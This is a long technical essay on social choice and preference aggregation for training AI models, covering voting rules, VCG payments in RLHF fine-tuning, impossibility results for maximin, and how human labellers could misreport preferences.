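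Aversion to inequality also varied within Layard and Oparina's sample. Happier people were less averse, as self-interest would predict, but people with higher incomes were more averse, which is the opposite of what self-interest would predict.

Surveys like these ask about imaginary people, but *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) studied a real allocation problem at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations that distribute it. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer a long drive, but other organisations may serve poorer neighbourhoods or have waited longer. The study's participants were 3 employees, 6 donors, 8 recipients and 6 volunteers (Procaccia, 2026, *Social Choice and AI*).

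Each participant built a computer model of who they thought should get the food, based on features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since an organisation's last donation. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the organisations, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count to recommend an organisation to the staff. In a test on past donations, the system spread food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, but Lee and colleagues caution that the way people built their models may have influenced those beliefs.

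These participants came closer to stating a welfare criterion than the people who helped write Anthropic's public constitution, because they had to say how much extra driving a fairer allocation was worth. But the models don't separate a participant's idea of fairness from what suits that participant. Lee and colleagues treat the models as beliefs about policy, while Pardeshi and colleagues later used 18 of them as utility functions in their simulations. If researchers can read the same data either way, a two-stage design will need more careful questions to separate views about fairness from personal preferences.

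Kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, involve a similar choice with much higher stakes. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) is an early example of building people's views about which patients should get priority into the matching algorithm.

### Taking the median or a vote

Suppose that A reports $p = 1$, B reports $p = 0.2$ and C reports maximin, which corresponds to $p = -\infty$. The average is then $-\infty$, so a single group that reports maximin would determine the result. The median is 0.2, which selects Y. A majority of the groups would also choose Y in this case, since B and C each select it under their own criteria. However, the groups might not report their criteria honestly.

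A direct vote on named criteria can lead to an outcome that most participants would not have chosen. If 40% of the participants vote for maximin, 35% for the average and 25% for $p = 0.5$, maximin wins and the developer releases Y. But the other 60% wanted a $p$ of at least 0.5 and would have chosen X. The developer would have released X if it had used the median $p$, which is 0.5.

Once a group has settled on a $p$, it may be able to serve it without learning anybody's exact utilities. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, assume that each voter's utilities come independently from the same distribution and that no option has an advantage in advance. With many voters and any finite $p$, the method with the best average result is then to give each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The points for place $k$ are

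$$s_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_{(k)}^{\,p} - 1}{p}\right]$$

where $U_{(k)}$ is the utility that a voter gets from the option in that place. At $p = 0$, the logarithm of $U_{(k)}$ replaces the fraction.

With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right scores for the average are 1 point for first place, ½ for second and 0 for third, which is the Borda count. For the geometric mean, second place gets ⅔ instead. For maximin, the best points system gives 1 point for first or second place and none for third, so in effect people vote against their last choice. In the running example, X gets one point each from A and B under all three systems, for a total of 2. Y comes second in every group's ranking, so its total is 1.5 under the average, 2 under the geometric mean and 3 under maximin. X therefore wins under the average, ties with Y under the geometric mean and loses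 under maximin.

A developer could therefore let people choose $p$ and then collect only rankings. But the guarantee only concerns the average over many possible electorates. A voter for whom third place is a disaster gives that option the same points as voters for whom it is a mild disappointment.

### Giving each view its share

The median and the majority vote can let the same side win every time. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) think this is the main danger when a group chooses a rule it will use repeatedly. They propose that people who make up 40% of the population should agree with at least 40% of the rule's pairwise rankings in the long run. Like the models in the food study, their rules score each option by a weighted sum of its features, so combining people's rules means choosing one set of weights.

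Suppose that 60% of participants rank a chatbot's responses only by caution, most cautious first, and 40% want the reverse. Responses also differ in brevity, which neither group cares about. Each ranking rule corresponds to an arrow on a graph with caution on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis. The majority's arrow points to 0° and the minority's to 180°. If the differences between responses are equally likely to point in any direction, two rules disagree about a share of pairs of responses equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

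The obvious way to combine the rules is to average the weights. Caution gets $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and brevity gets 0, so the combined arrow still points to 0°. The majority agrees with every ranking and the minority with none. Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean instead, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. Here that means choosing the angle $t$ that minimises

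$$0.6\,t^2 + 0.4\,(180 - t)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1.2\,t = 0.8\,(180 - t)$, so $t = 72$. The majority's arrow is 72° away and agrees with $1 - 72/180 = 60\%$ of the rankings, while the minority's is 108° away and agrees with 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption about how the options vary, the angular mean gives every group at least its share for any number of groups and features.

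However, the resulting rule is odd. An arrow at 72° gives caution a weight of 0.31 and brevity 0.95, so the chatbot would mostly choose responses by length, which nobody asked for. The two groups would get their shares much as they would from tossing a biased coin. An arrow at −72°, which rewards long responses, does equally well. Both groups might prefer to take turns openly. A method that does something similar, by reducing the weight of voters who have already had their way, can also guarantee shares within each batch of options, which Baharav and colleagues prove no fixed set of weights can do.

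They compared five methods on real data, using the rules of 137 participants in a study of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, 404 in a study of kidney allocation and 19 from the food study. The average angle between two participants' rules was 21° in the car study, 57° in the kidney study and 62° in the food study, and all five methods gave nearly the same results. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each dataset, choosing the two that spread the participants' rules as far apart as possible. In the kidney data, the worst-treated participant then got 0.3 times their fair share under the ordinary average and 3.3 times under the angular mean.

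With 404 participants, one person's fair share is 1/404 of the rankings, so even 3.3 times that share is less than 1% of them. Proportionality therefore matters a lot for a group with 40% of the population but very little for someone whose view nobody else shares.

### Which rule picks the rule?

Each of these methods is a rule that somebody chose. A critic can demand a vote on whether to use the median, then a vote on how to hold that vote, and so on indefinitely. This objection matters in practice because the choice of method can decide the result. In the example with 40%, 35% and 25%, one method led to Y and the other to X.

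One reply is to look for a rule that would be chosen under its own procedure, which economists call self-selective. Suppose that A and B want the sum criterion and C wants maximin, and that they disagree about whether a majority should decide or whether any departure from maximin should require unanimity. A and B will favour majority rule, since it gives them the sum, and C will favour unanimity. Majority rule wins if a majority decides between the two procedures, but unanimity survives if it is already in force and only a unanimous vote can replace it. A related term, self-stable, describes a constitution whose amendment procedure would leave its ordinary voting rule in place. These tests can eliminate procedures that would lead to their own replacement, but majority rule and unanimity both pass in this example.

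A group can also vote on principles that a good rule should satisfy, which social choice theorists call axioms. In a procedure called Voting by Axioms, the group ranks its axioms and, in each case, follows the highest-ranked one that leaves only one possible outcome. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, show that this procedure can violate the axioms it uses. Suppose the first axiom permits two rules. Both choose X in case 1, but in case 2 one chooses X and the other Y. The second axiom permits two other rules. In case 1 one chooses Y and the other Z, but both choose Z in case 2. The procedure then chooses X in case 1 and Z in case 2, which no rule permitted by either axiom would do.

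Abramowitz and Mattei point out that this makes it easy to mislead people about how a decision was made. A developer might tell supporters of maximin that it used maximin to decide a particular question. But if the sum criterion would have applied had people's preferences been different, maximin was never really the rule. The explanation does no harm to someone who cares only about the outcome, but it deceives someone who cares about the procedure.

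A third approach is to choose the rule that gives the most consistent results on the voters' own rankings. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) split the voters into two halves at random, apply each candidate rule to both halves and pick the rule whose two results differ least on average. In their example, a third of the voters rank three options a, b, c, a third rank them a, c, b, and a third rank them b, c, a. Each option comes last equally often, so a rule that counts last places gives either ties or opposite orders in the two halves. The expected disagreement, counting 1 for a reversed pair and ½ for a tie, is at least 1.5 for this rule and at most 1.31 for a rule that counts first places, so the method picks the rule that counts first places.

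Consistency is attractive for AI training, where the feedback comes from a limited number of people and the model shouldn't depend too much on who they happened to be. But it has little to do with fairness. A test like this would probably count against maximin, since the result can depend on which half contains the worst-off person. That seems a better reason to recruit more people than to give up maximin. Berker and colleagues also prove that raising an option in some voters' rankings can hurt it, because the procedure may then switch rules. And the group still has to agree that consistency is the right standard, so the regress continues, although this may be easier to agree on than a welfare criterion.

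A group may also be able to avoid choosing a single rule. Abramowitz and Mattei describe a 2005 proposal by Franz Dietrich in which each person names a rule and the group adopts the outcome that most of those rules select in the case at hand. For example, three people with $p$ at 1, 0.52 and 0.32 disagree about the criterion, but all of them choose X. The food study is similar, since every participant's model votes on every donation. Such a procedure is joint rather than two-stage, because the group never fixes one criterion before considering preferences.

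The regress only matters when different procedures lead to different policies. On the three real datasets, all five methods gave nearly the same results, and in DeepMind's experiment with group statements the choice of criterion hardly mattered either. The two British surveys suggest that it sometimes will, since their estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.30. Before asking anyone to argue about procedure, a developer could run several procedures on pilot data to see whether they lead to different policies.

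## If participants can be charged, which criteria can be served truthfully?

Suppose a group has already chosen a welfare criterion, so the developer only has to collect preferences. If the criterion is the sum, the developer can make honesty each participant's best choice by charging participants for the effect of their reports. No system of charges can do this for maximin or the criteria between maximin and the sum.

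### VCG charges under the sum criterion

Without charges, C can manipulate the sum criterion in the running example. X gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 1; Y gives each of them 5; and Z gives them 0, 4 and 9. If C reports 0 for X and 10 for Y, the totals become 18 for X, 20 for Y and 13 for Z. The developer then trains Y rather than X, and C's utility rises from 1 to 5.

VCG charges remove the incentive for this lie. A group's charge is the amount the other two groups lose because the developer trains X instead of the policy that would be best for those two alone.

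| Group | Best policy for the other two | Their total under it | Their total under X | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| B | X | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | X | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A pays 4 because its report changes the outcome from Z to X, which lowers the total for B and C by 4. B and C pay nothing because X would still win if either were left out. If C now tells the same lie, Y replaces X, and the total for A and B falls from 18 to 10. C pays 8 for a policy it values only 4 points more than X, and ends up with −3 instead of 1.

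The same reasoning works for any utilities. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest reported total. Participant $i$ pays

$$t_i = \max_\pi \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(\pi) - \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(\pi^*)$$

and is left with

$$u_i(\pi^*) - t_i = \Big[u_i(\pi^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(\pi^*)\Big] - \max_\pi \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(\pi)$$

The last term depends only on other people's reports, so participant $i$ cannot influence it. The term in brackets is the total, calculated with $i$'s true utilities and everyone else's reported ones. Participant $i$ therefore wants the developer to choose the policy that maximises this total, and an honest report leads the developer to choose it.

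The proof assumes that each point charged lowers a participant's utility by one point, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. In practice, this means measuring utility by how much money a group would pay to have one policy rather than another. The sum criterion then favours groups with more money to spend, which isn't what most people mean by counting everyone equally. Dropping the assumption may not solve this problem. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) considers a wider class of utilities and requires that participants never lose by taking part and never receive money. Under these and some further conditions, the only truthful rules still maximise a weighted total of what people are willing to pay, adjusted by a fixed amount for each option.

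### Charges for fine-tuning a language model

Charges make more sense when organisations buy a model together than when members of the public give their opinions about a chatbot. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialities. The groups have to divide the cost of training anyway, and the charges are one way to do it.

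In their "RLHF game", group $i$ has $w_i$ members with the same tastes. The provider announces how it will train the model and how it will charge for it. Each group then reports a reward model and its size, and the provider trains the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) - D(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $v_i(\pi)$ is the average score that group $i$'s reward model gives to the policy's responses, and $D$ is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty belongs to no group, so the ordinary VCG formula doesn't cover it. Sun and colleagues count it as part of everyone else's welfare:

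$$W_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}}), \qquad t_i = \max_\pi W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

This charge is called the affine-maximiser payment. A group's net utility after paying is again the whole objective minus an amount it can't influence, so honesty is its best strategy whatever the others report. An honest group also never has negative net utility, because reward-model scores are never negative.

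In a small example, the starting model gives two responses, a and b, equally often. Group 1 scores them 1 and 0.5, and group 2 scores them 0.5 and 1. Each group has one member, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common measure of drift in RLHF. If both groups are honest, the trained model gives each response half the time, and group 1's average true score is 0.75. If group 1 reports a score of 0 for b, the model gives a 62% of the time, and that average rises to 0.81. But group 1's charge also rises, from 0.03 to 0.12, so its net utility falls from 0.72 to 0.69.

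Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by understating its score for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. If the scores must add up to 1, the group also overstates its score for its favourite. Sun and colleagues prove this for groups whose scores are all above zero and not all equal, provided the trained model gives every response some probability. A second theorem covers most cases in which the lowest score is already zero.

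Groups can also lie about their size, which determines their weight in the objective. The charge deters this too, because exaggerating the number of members inflates the group's reported total utility, $w_i v_i$, just as exaggerating the scores does. These weights are part of the welfare criterion, so groups are reporting something that affects the criterion along with their preferences. But a group's size is a fact, unlike a preference for maximin, which is an opinion about fairness.

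### Alternative charges and the cost of computing them

A developer has little room to change these charges. Sun and colleagues prove that, with common penalties such as KL divergence, any two charging rules that make honest reporting each group's best choice can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. The developer could give every group a fixed discount, for example, but couldn't reduce the charge only for more extreme reports.

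If everyone already knows the groups' sizes, this follows from a standard result, because a reported reward model can change gradually into any other. If groups also report their sizes, a report can't change gradually from three members to four, because sizes are whole numbers. The proof therefore connects reports of different sizes through a report that gives every response the same score, since the group's size then has no effect on the policy. The proof also requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the policy, which is true with KL divergence.

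If the developer also wants never to pay a group or leave an honest group with negative net utility, the affine-maximiser payment is the lowest possible charge, and any alternative must come arbitrarily close to it in some cases.

Calculating these charges is expensive. To charge group $i$, the developer has to know which policy would have been best without that group, which means training the model again. With ten groups, that makes ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

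- The developer can look for the best policy among the versions of the model saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, and charges are never negative. But a group's report affects which versions exist, so the guarantee of truthfulness no longer strictly holds, although exploiting this would be difficult.
- The developer can train without each group but stop early. Honesty remains the best strategy because the group can't influence that run. However, the final model may be better for the other groups than the half-trained one, in which case the developer would have to pay the group instead of charging it.

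Reward models will also contain errors. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, a group with $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences, which may be too little for it to bother working out the best lie.

### Experiments with Llama-2

The researchers tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a small and now dated open model from Meta. In one task, a group that wanted a harmless assistant shared the model with a group that wanted a funny one. In the second task, one group prioritized faithfulness to the original in summaries of Reddit posts, and the other prioritized overall quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid retraining for every possible report, the researchers trained one model on each reward model, combined the two trained models in different proportions, and had the mechanism choose from the resulting set.

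The experiments tested two simple lies. A group could exaggerate its size, or it could subtract some of the other group's reward model from its own to exaggerate their disagreement. Both lies could get the group a model it liked better, but once the group had to pay, honesty gave it the highest net utility in every case.

In another simulation, with three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, the first group claimed to be twice its actual size. Its utility before charges rose from 1.05 to 3.54, but its utility after charges fell from 0.43 to −1.83. Without charges, the group would have gained from a lie that reduced total welfare from 6.94 to 4.68.

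The experiments involved no real people, and the theorem guarantees that honesty is best whenever the provider chooses the best policy from a fixed set. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about the incentive to lie. A group needs no special knowledge to exaggerate its size, and this alone changed which model the provider chose.

### Why no charges work for maximin

Sun and colleagues point out that their payment doesn't extend to Nash welfare or to MaxMin-RLHF, the method that trains for the worst-off group, because these objectives aren't sums. They leave open whether other charges might work, but the running example shows that none can for maximin.

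If B and C don't change their reports, A's charge can depend only on which policy the developer trains. If two reports led to the same policy at different charges, A would always make the cheaper one. Suppose A might have either of two sets of true utilities for X, Y and Z.

- If A's utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the lowest utility is 1 under X, 5 under Y and 0 under Z, so maximin selects Y. A would rather have X by 5 points. To stop A from lying to get it, X must cost A at least 5 more than Y.
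- If A's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, the lowest utility is 1 under X and 0 under the other two, so maximin selects X. A prefers X to Y by only 1 point. X may therefore cost at most 1 more than Y, or A would lie to get Y.

No charge can be both at least 5 and at most 1. Allowing blends of the policies doesn't remove this conflict. When A's utilities are 10, 5 and 0, every blend that is best under maximin gives A exactly 5, so X must still cost at least 5 more. When A's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, A would still pay at most 1 for X.

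Putting all reports on a common scale doesn't help either. One option in the RLHF game is to fix each group's highest score, which here might mean that A must always give some policy a 10. Suppose B values a fourth policy, W, at 0. Maximin would never select W, but A could value it at 10 and still have utilities of 1, 0 and 0 for the others, which brings back the contradiction. A language model can give a huge number of responses, so one group will usually love some response that another hates.

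Charges reveal how much participant A would pay to replace one policy with another, but maximin depends on how well off A is. If A's utilities from three policies are 1, 0 and 0, maximin chooses the policy A prefers because A is badly off, even though A hardly cares which policy is chosen.

Other criteria fail for the same reason. The two sets of utilities above rule out every power mean with $p$ below about 0.30, including Nash welfare, since all of them select Y in the first case and X in the second. Ruling out $p = 0.52$, the value that fitted Layard and Oparina's British survey, takes a different pair. The power mean with this $p$ selects Y if A's utilities are 10, 7 and 0, so X must cost A at least 3 more than Y. But it selects X if they are 2, 0 and 0, so X can cost A at most 2 more, which contradicts the first requirement.

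### Cycle monotonicity

A general test shows which rules charges can make truthful. Fix everyone else's reports and take any list of utilities $u^1, \dots, u^k$ that one participant might have. Let $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^k$ be the policies that the rule selects in each case, and close the loop by setting $\pi^0 = \pi^k$. The rule satisfies cycle monotonicity if, for every such list,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[u^j(\pi^j) - u^j(\pi^{j-1})\right] \ge 0$$

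Each term is how much a participant with utilities $u^j$ gains by getting the policy meant for them instead of the previous one on the list. If honesty is best, this gain must be at least the difference in charge between the two policies. These differences add up to zero around a complete loop, so the gains must add up to at least zero. In the maximin example, the two gains are 5 − 10 = −5 and 1 − 0 = 1, which add up to −4.

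The economist Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 the converse, that suitable charges exist for every rule that passes the test. With one report fixed as a starting point, the charge for any other report is the smallest sum of gains along any chain of reports from the starting point to it. The sum can't fall without limit because no loop has a negative total.

This result holds for any set of possible utilities, but checking every loop is hard. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) explains when it is enough to check loops of two, a condition called weak monotonicity. The rule must have finitely many possible outcomes, and the set of possible utilities must be convex, meaning that any average of two sets of utilities a participant could have is also one they could have. *Convex Choice* (2024) extends an earlier result of this kind to more general utilities. It requires that the gap between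 the values of two outcomes only rises or only falls along a straight line between any two of a participant's possible types.

One such line shows where maximin goes wrong. Suppose A's utilities change steadily from 1, 0 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0. A's preference for X over Y grows from 1 point to 5, so a truthful rule could switch from Y to X along the way but not from X to Y. Maximin instead switches from X to Y once A's utilities pass 2.8, 1 and 0, because A is then better off under Y than C is under X.

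*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states the same condition geometrically. Under a truthful rule, a participant gets the policy that is best for them after its charge. For each policy, this net utility rises in a straight line with the participant's utility for it. Taking the highest line at each point gives a convex curve, which never gets less steep from left to right. A rule meets the condition exactly when the policies it selects are the slopes of such a curve.

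### Roberts' theorem

Cycle monotonicity can test a proposed rule but doesn't list the rules that pass. A theorem published by Kevin Roberts in 1979 does, under stronger assumptions. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, restate it for a choice between three or more options. Each participant's value for each option may be any real number, and for every option there must be some set of reports that makes it win. If charges can make a deterministic rule strategyproof, that rule must then choose the option $a$ that maximises

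$$\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(a) - \kappa(a)$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are zero or more, with at least one above zero, and $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap for each option. Rules of this form are called affine maximisers. They include the sum criterion, with equal weights and no handicaps, and a dictatorship, in which only one person has a positive weight. The objective in the RLHF game has the same form, with group sizes as weights and the penalty for drift as the handicap. Maximin does not.

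The assumption that values may be any real number matters because a developer would probably ask for values on a limited scale. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people, options a, b and c, and values between 0 and 1. The rule selects c whenever the first person prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5. Otherwise, it selects the option with the highest total value, after applying a handicap of 1.5 to option a. Charges can make this rule truthful, although it is not an affine maximiser.

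However, that rule gives c special treatment. Mishra and Sen's main result concerns neutral rules, which treat all options alike. If values can lie anywhere between two limits, charges can make a neutral rule truthful only if it maximises a weighted sum without handicaps. Maximin and the other power means are neutral because they depend only on the utilities, not on which policy produced them, so charges cannot make any power mean with $p$ below 1 truthful on such a scale.

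### Payments that serve other aggregation rules

A result by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) seems to contradict this. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, they consider a family of aggregation rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, and propose payments that make truthful reporting the best strategy. They contrast this family with the single egalitarian rule in MaxMin-RLHF.

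This is because Park and colleagues assume people want something different. Each labeller reports probabilities over the possible answers to show how much they like each one. The labeller's utility depends on the distance between this report and the combined probabilities, and on any cost the mechanism imposes, but not directly on how good the model's answers are for that person. With utilities defined this way, Park and colleagues show that their aggregation rule maximises social welfare, so it is again a sum criterion.

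Suppose that three people would give an answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If each person's utility falls with the square of the distance between their probability and the combined one, the average, 0.5, maximises the sum of their utilities. If utility falls in proportion to the distance itself, the median, 0.4, maximises the sum. Both rules are therefore utilitarian, but they assume different utility functions.

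A developer can't decide what labellers care about. If they care about the answers they will get from the model, and the group has chosen maximin, redefining their utility as a distance won't give them a reason to be honest. There is also no conflict with Roberts' theorem, which applies only when a participant could have any combination of values for the options, because here a single set of probabilities determines all of a labeller's values.

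### Charges based on comparisons

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) shows that VCG payments can still work approximately when people only compare options. Its example is an electricity grid whose operator asks households to shift their heating or cooling to other times. Households find it hard to put a price on the discomfort, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer.

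The mechanism asks each household $K$ questions, estimates its costs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then computes the schedule and the payments as if the estimates were exact. The most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine its costs. Halving this limit takes about four times as many questions. In a simulation with 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated or understated its costs in its answers gained at most 0.03 under VCG, compared with up to 0.22 when the grid paid households their estimated costs.

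The theory allows each household's cost to depend on the whole allocation, so it might carry over to a policy that everyone shares. But it would need many comparisons from each person, and it estimates each person's costs separately, while ordinary RLHF pools everyone's answers. It also assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features.

Landolt and colleagues further assume that they know how consistently each household chooses, so they don't mistake a household that chooses consistently for one with more at stake. A developer without this knowledge could probably include money in some of the questions. If A is as likely to choose X with a charge of 5 as Y without a charge, X is worth 5 more than Y to A, however consistently A chooses.

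The sum criterion works better with comparison data than maximin does. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of a person's utilities, but that constant changes neither the policy with the highest total utility nor the VCG charges.

### What stage one can elect

In a two-stage design, participants could choose maximin in stage one, which the developer could not then serve truthfully in stage two. The developer could avoid this by allowing only weighted sums on the stage-one ballot, so that people would vote on how much each group should count. VCG charges still make truthful reporting optimal under unequal weights if the developer divides each group's charge by that group's weight.

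Supporters of maximin may find weights a poor substitute for it. Suppose they ask for a larger weight for C, the worst-off group under X. X still wins until C's weight reaches 1.75 times that of the others. Above that, Z wins and A gets nothing. Y, the policy they want, does not win under any weights. A handicap of 5 points could make Y win, with a total of 20 against 19 for X. But the developer would have to fix the handicap before seeing anyone's preferences, so it would favour Y even when Y was bad for everyone.

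The developer could also train X and compensate C with money. If the groups shared X's total of 19 equally, each would have 6.33, which is better than the 5 they get from Y. But if A valued X at 13 instead of 10, an equal share would be 7.33, and A would have to pay 2 more for the same policy. A could avoid this by reporting 10. Exact equality is therefore incompatible with honest reporting, although the developer could still pay C a fixed sum that doesn't depend on C's report.

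If participants reject these compromises and insist on maximin, the developer can apply it to the preferences they report, but some groups can then gain by lying.

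## If participants cannot be charged, what does truthfulness cost?

Developers can seldom charge the people whose preferences they collect. Annotators work for pay, and members of the public have little reason to answer a survey that might charge them. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical" and study training methods that don't use them. Influence over other decisions can sometimes take the place of money. But when there is only one decision and no one can be charged, a truthful method can lose much of the welfare the developer wanted to maximise.

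### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When there are only two options, nobody gains under majority rule by voting for the one they like less. Adding a third option can give some voters a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose the option with the most first-place votes wins, and 45% of voters like X best, 40% Y and 15% Z. If everyone votes honestly, X wins. But if Z's supporters prefer Y to X, they can vote for Y and make it win with 55%.

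Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships, in which the same person's favourite always wins. The result assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, that at least three options can win, and that the rule doesn't use chance. Nobody gains by lying in a dictatorship, because the dictator gets what they ask for and nobody else's report affects the outcome.

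In 1977, Gibbard studied voting rules that use chance. He showed that if voters may have any preferences, and an option that everyone likes best must win, the only truthful rule is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one participant at random and adopts that person's favourite policy. The participants' chances of being drawn need not be equal, but they can't depend on the reports. Without the unanimity requirement, a truthful rule may also include "duples", which choose between two options fixed in advance. For example, a vote between Y and Z is a duple, and it would ignore X even if everyone preferred X.

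In the running example, X gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 1, Y gives each of them 5, and Z gives them 0, 4 and 9. X is the favourite of A and B, and Z is the favourite of C. Random dictatorship with equal chances therefore yields X with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3. The expected total is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 19 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 13 = 17$$

compared with 19 under the sum criterion. A and B can each expect 6.67 and C can expect 3.67, which is better for C than the 1 it gets from X. Y never wins, because it is nobody's favourite.

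This leaves little to decide in the first stage of a two-stage design. The groups would face the same lottery whether they elected the sum or maximin, because the lottery uses only their favourites. They could still vote on the lottery's chances. If C's chance rose from 1/3 to 1/2, the three groups' expected utilities would be 5, 6 and 5, which matches the best result possible under maximin here. But choosing 1/2 would require knowing the utilities beforehand, and the chances must be fixed before anyone reports their utilities.

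### How one labeller can steer existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate two methods built for conflicting preferences. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. We can call the features in their examples detail and humour. Response a has ½ of each, while response b has ¾ detail and no humour.

The first method picks the response with the highest sum of reported utilities. Labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about humour, each with a weight of 1. Response a gives each of them a utility of ½, for a total of 1, and response b gives ¾ to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2. If both label honestly, the method picks a. If labeller 1 instead labels as if humour were as bad as detail is good, a appears to be worth 0 to labeller 1, so its total drops to ½ and b wins with ¾. Labeller 1's true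 utility rises from ½ to ¾.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. Suppose labeller 2 now gives both features a weight of ½, so that a is worth ½ to them and b is worth ⅜. With honest reports, the minimum is ½ for a and ⅜ for b, so the method picks a. After the lie, the reported minimum for a is 0, so the method picks b. Letting the policy blend the two responses reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. The method would then pick b four times out of seven, and labeller 1 would get about 0.64.

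One labeller's lie can also reduce total utility by far more than that labeller gains. In another of the paper's examples, the other labellers get high utility from response a and none from b, while labeller 1 gets none from a and a tiny amount from b. Response b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If labeller 1 pretends to care intensely about that feature, the developer chooses b, and total utility falls from nearly the highest possible to nearly zero.

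### The limit of 1/k

A strategyproof method would prevent these lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total, where $k$ is the number of labellers. Their proof turns RLHF into an election with one prompt and many possible responses. Each response has its own feature, so a labeller's weights can express any ranking. Every labeller gets 1 from their favourite response, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest.

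A strategyproof training method has to act as a strategyproof voting rule on these rankings. If it doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities:

- If one labeller is a dictator, everyone else may have the dictator's second choice as their favourite and get nothing from the dictator's own favourite. The method then gets a total of 1 when almost $k$ was available.
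- If only two responses can ever win, all the labellers may agree that both are nearly worthless.

For methods that use chance, the paper describes labellers who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. If ten labellers each value this compromise at 0.99, choosing it yields a total value of 9.9. Random dictatorship never picks it and gets about 1. Mixing in duples hardly helps when many responses could be the compromise, because each duple covers only two of them.

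This part of the proof looks less secure. Gibbard's result concerns rules that are truthful for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking. The proof only shows that its voting rule is truthful for the particular utilities just described, so the rule might not be truthful for others. This gap matters only when the rule uses chance, because a ranking settles which of two certain outcomes a voter prefers, but not whether they prefer a sure second choice to a gamble on the first. The $1/k$ limit for randomised training is therefore better treated as the researchers' claim than as settled.

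Random dictatorship does reach $1/k$ if no utility is negative. Write $\pi_i$ for labeller $i$'s favourite policy and $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest total. With equal chances, the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \sum_j u_j(\pi_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i(\pi_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i(\pi^*)$$

The first step drops what each labeller's favourite gives the other labellers, which is at least zero. The second step holds because each labeller values their favourite at least as much as $\pi^*$. The last expression is the best total divided by $k$.

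With a thousand labellers, this guarantee is nearly worthless, because it covers only a tenth of one per cent of the best total. In the running example, the lottery's expected total is 17 out of a possible 19, well above the guaranteed 6.33. But such ratios depend on where the utility scales start. If everyone's utilities were 6 points lower, X would have a total of 1 and the lottery an expected total of −1. The lottery would still lose 2 points, but it would no longer achieve a positive share of the best total.

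### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting which policies are possible. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to that labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the weights that the data cannot rule out.
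3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Each labeller's weights are uncertain, so this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by the lowest value it could have within that range, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the method "pessimistic". It guards against policies that look good only because of an estimation error.

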